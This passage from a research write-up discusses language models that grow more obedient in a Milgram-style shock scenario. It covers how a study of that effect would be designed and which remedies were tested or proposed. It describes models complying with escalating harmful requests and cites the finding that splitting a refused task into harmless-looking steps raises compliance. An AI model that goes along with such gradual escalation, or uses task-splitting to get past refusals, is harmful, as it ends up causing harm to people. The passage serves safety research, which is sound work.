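The learner would be in the same state in all three versions. If a model presses button 9 more often in the first version than in the second, it matters that the earlier acts were its own. If the first two give the same result but the third gives less obedience, a visible series of presses is enough to increase obedience, whoever made them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between obedience rates of 50 and 70 percent, a researcher would need about 93 runs of each version, which is a small study for a model, though it would be a large one with people.

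Such an experiment would have to begin with conversations the model itself had produced, since Khullar and colleagues found weaker effects with text from elsewhere. Its results would apply only to that model, because a hundred runs would test the same model each time rather than a hundred different teachers.

### Remedies

Pihlakas and Dagohoy measured the effect of only one of the remedies they suggest, keeping a model's objections in its history. When comments were kept, 25 percent of runs finished, compared with 36 percent when they were not, though the benefit varied a great deal between models.

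Keeping the full history can also cause problems. Models seemed to produce more garbled replies when they could see more of their own comments, though no person had checked this. Pihlakas and Dagohoy also cite other research in which trimming the history to essential instructions improved performance. A developer might keep a short record of objections and discard the rest, but would need to test that separately.

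They also recommend that models weigh the full stakes of each request. A model at button 10 would then consider what that shock would do to the learner, instead of how much worse it is than the shock from button 9. They did not test whether this helps. The closest evidence comes from Khullar and colleagues, who found that a model largely stops favoring its own actions when it judges them in a new conversation. Letting it reason longer in the original conversation had no consistent effect.

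A model reviewing the requests in a new conversation should be shown the whole history, presented as a record of what somebody else has done. The latest request is not enough, because harm can build up over several requests that look innocent separately. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite research in which splitting a refused task into harmless-looking steps raised compliance by 16 percent on average. Presenting the history as somebody else's should help if the problem is self-justification. If the earlier messages are themselves misleading, they could mislead the reviewing model too, and the review would need facts from outside the conversation.

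Training on long conversations is the remedy with the least evidence. Pihlakas and Dagohoy call for training that makes models resistant to gradual violations, but they only tested existing models. Such training would need examples in which a model complies for a while and then stops, so that earlier compliance no longer predicts more of it. It would also need long conversations that stay harmless, or the model might learn to be suspicious of any long conversation. To test the training, developers could compare how often the model complies with the same final request after a gradual series and on its own, and check whether the gap had narrowed.
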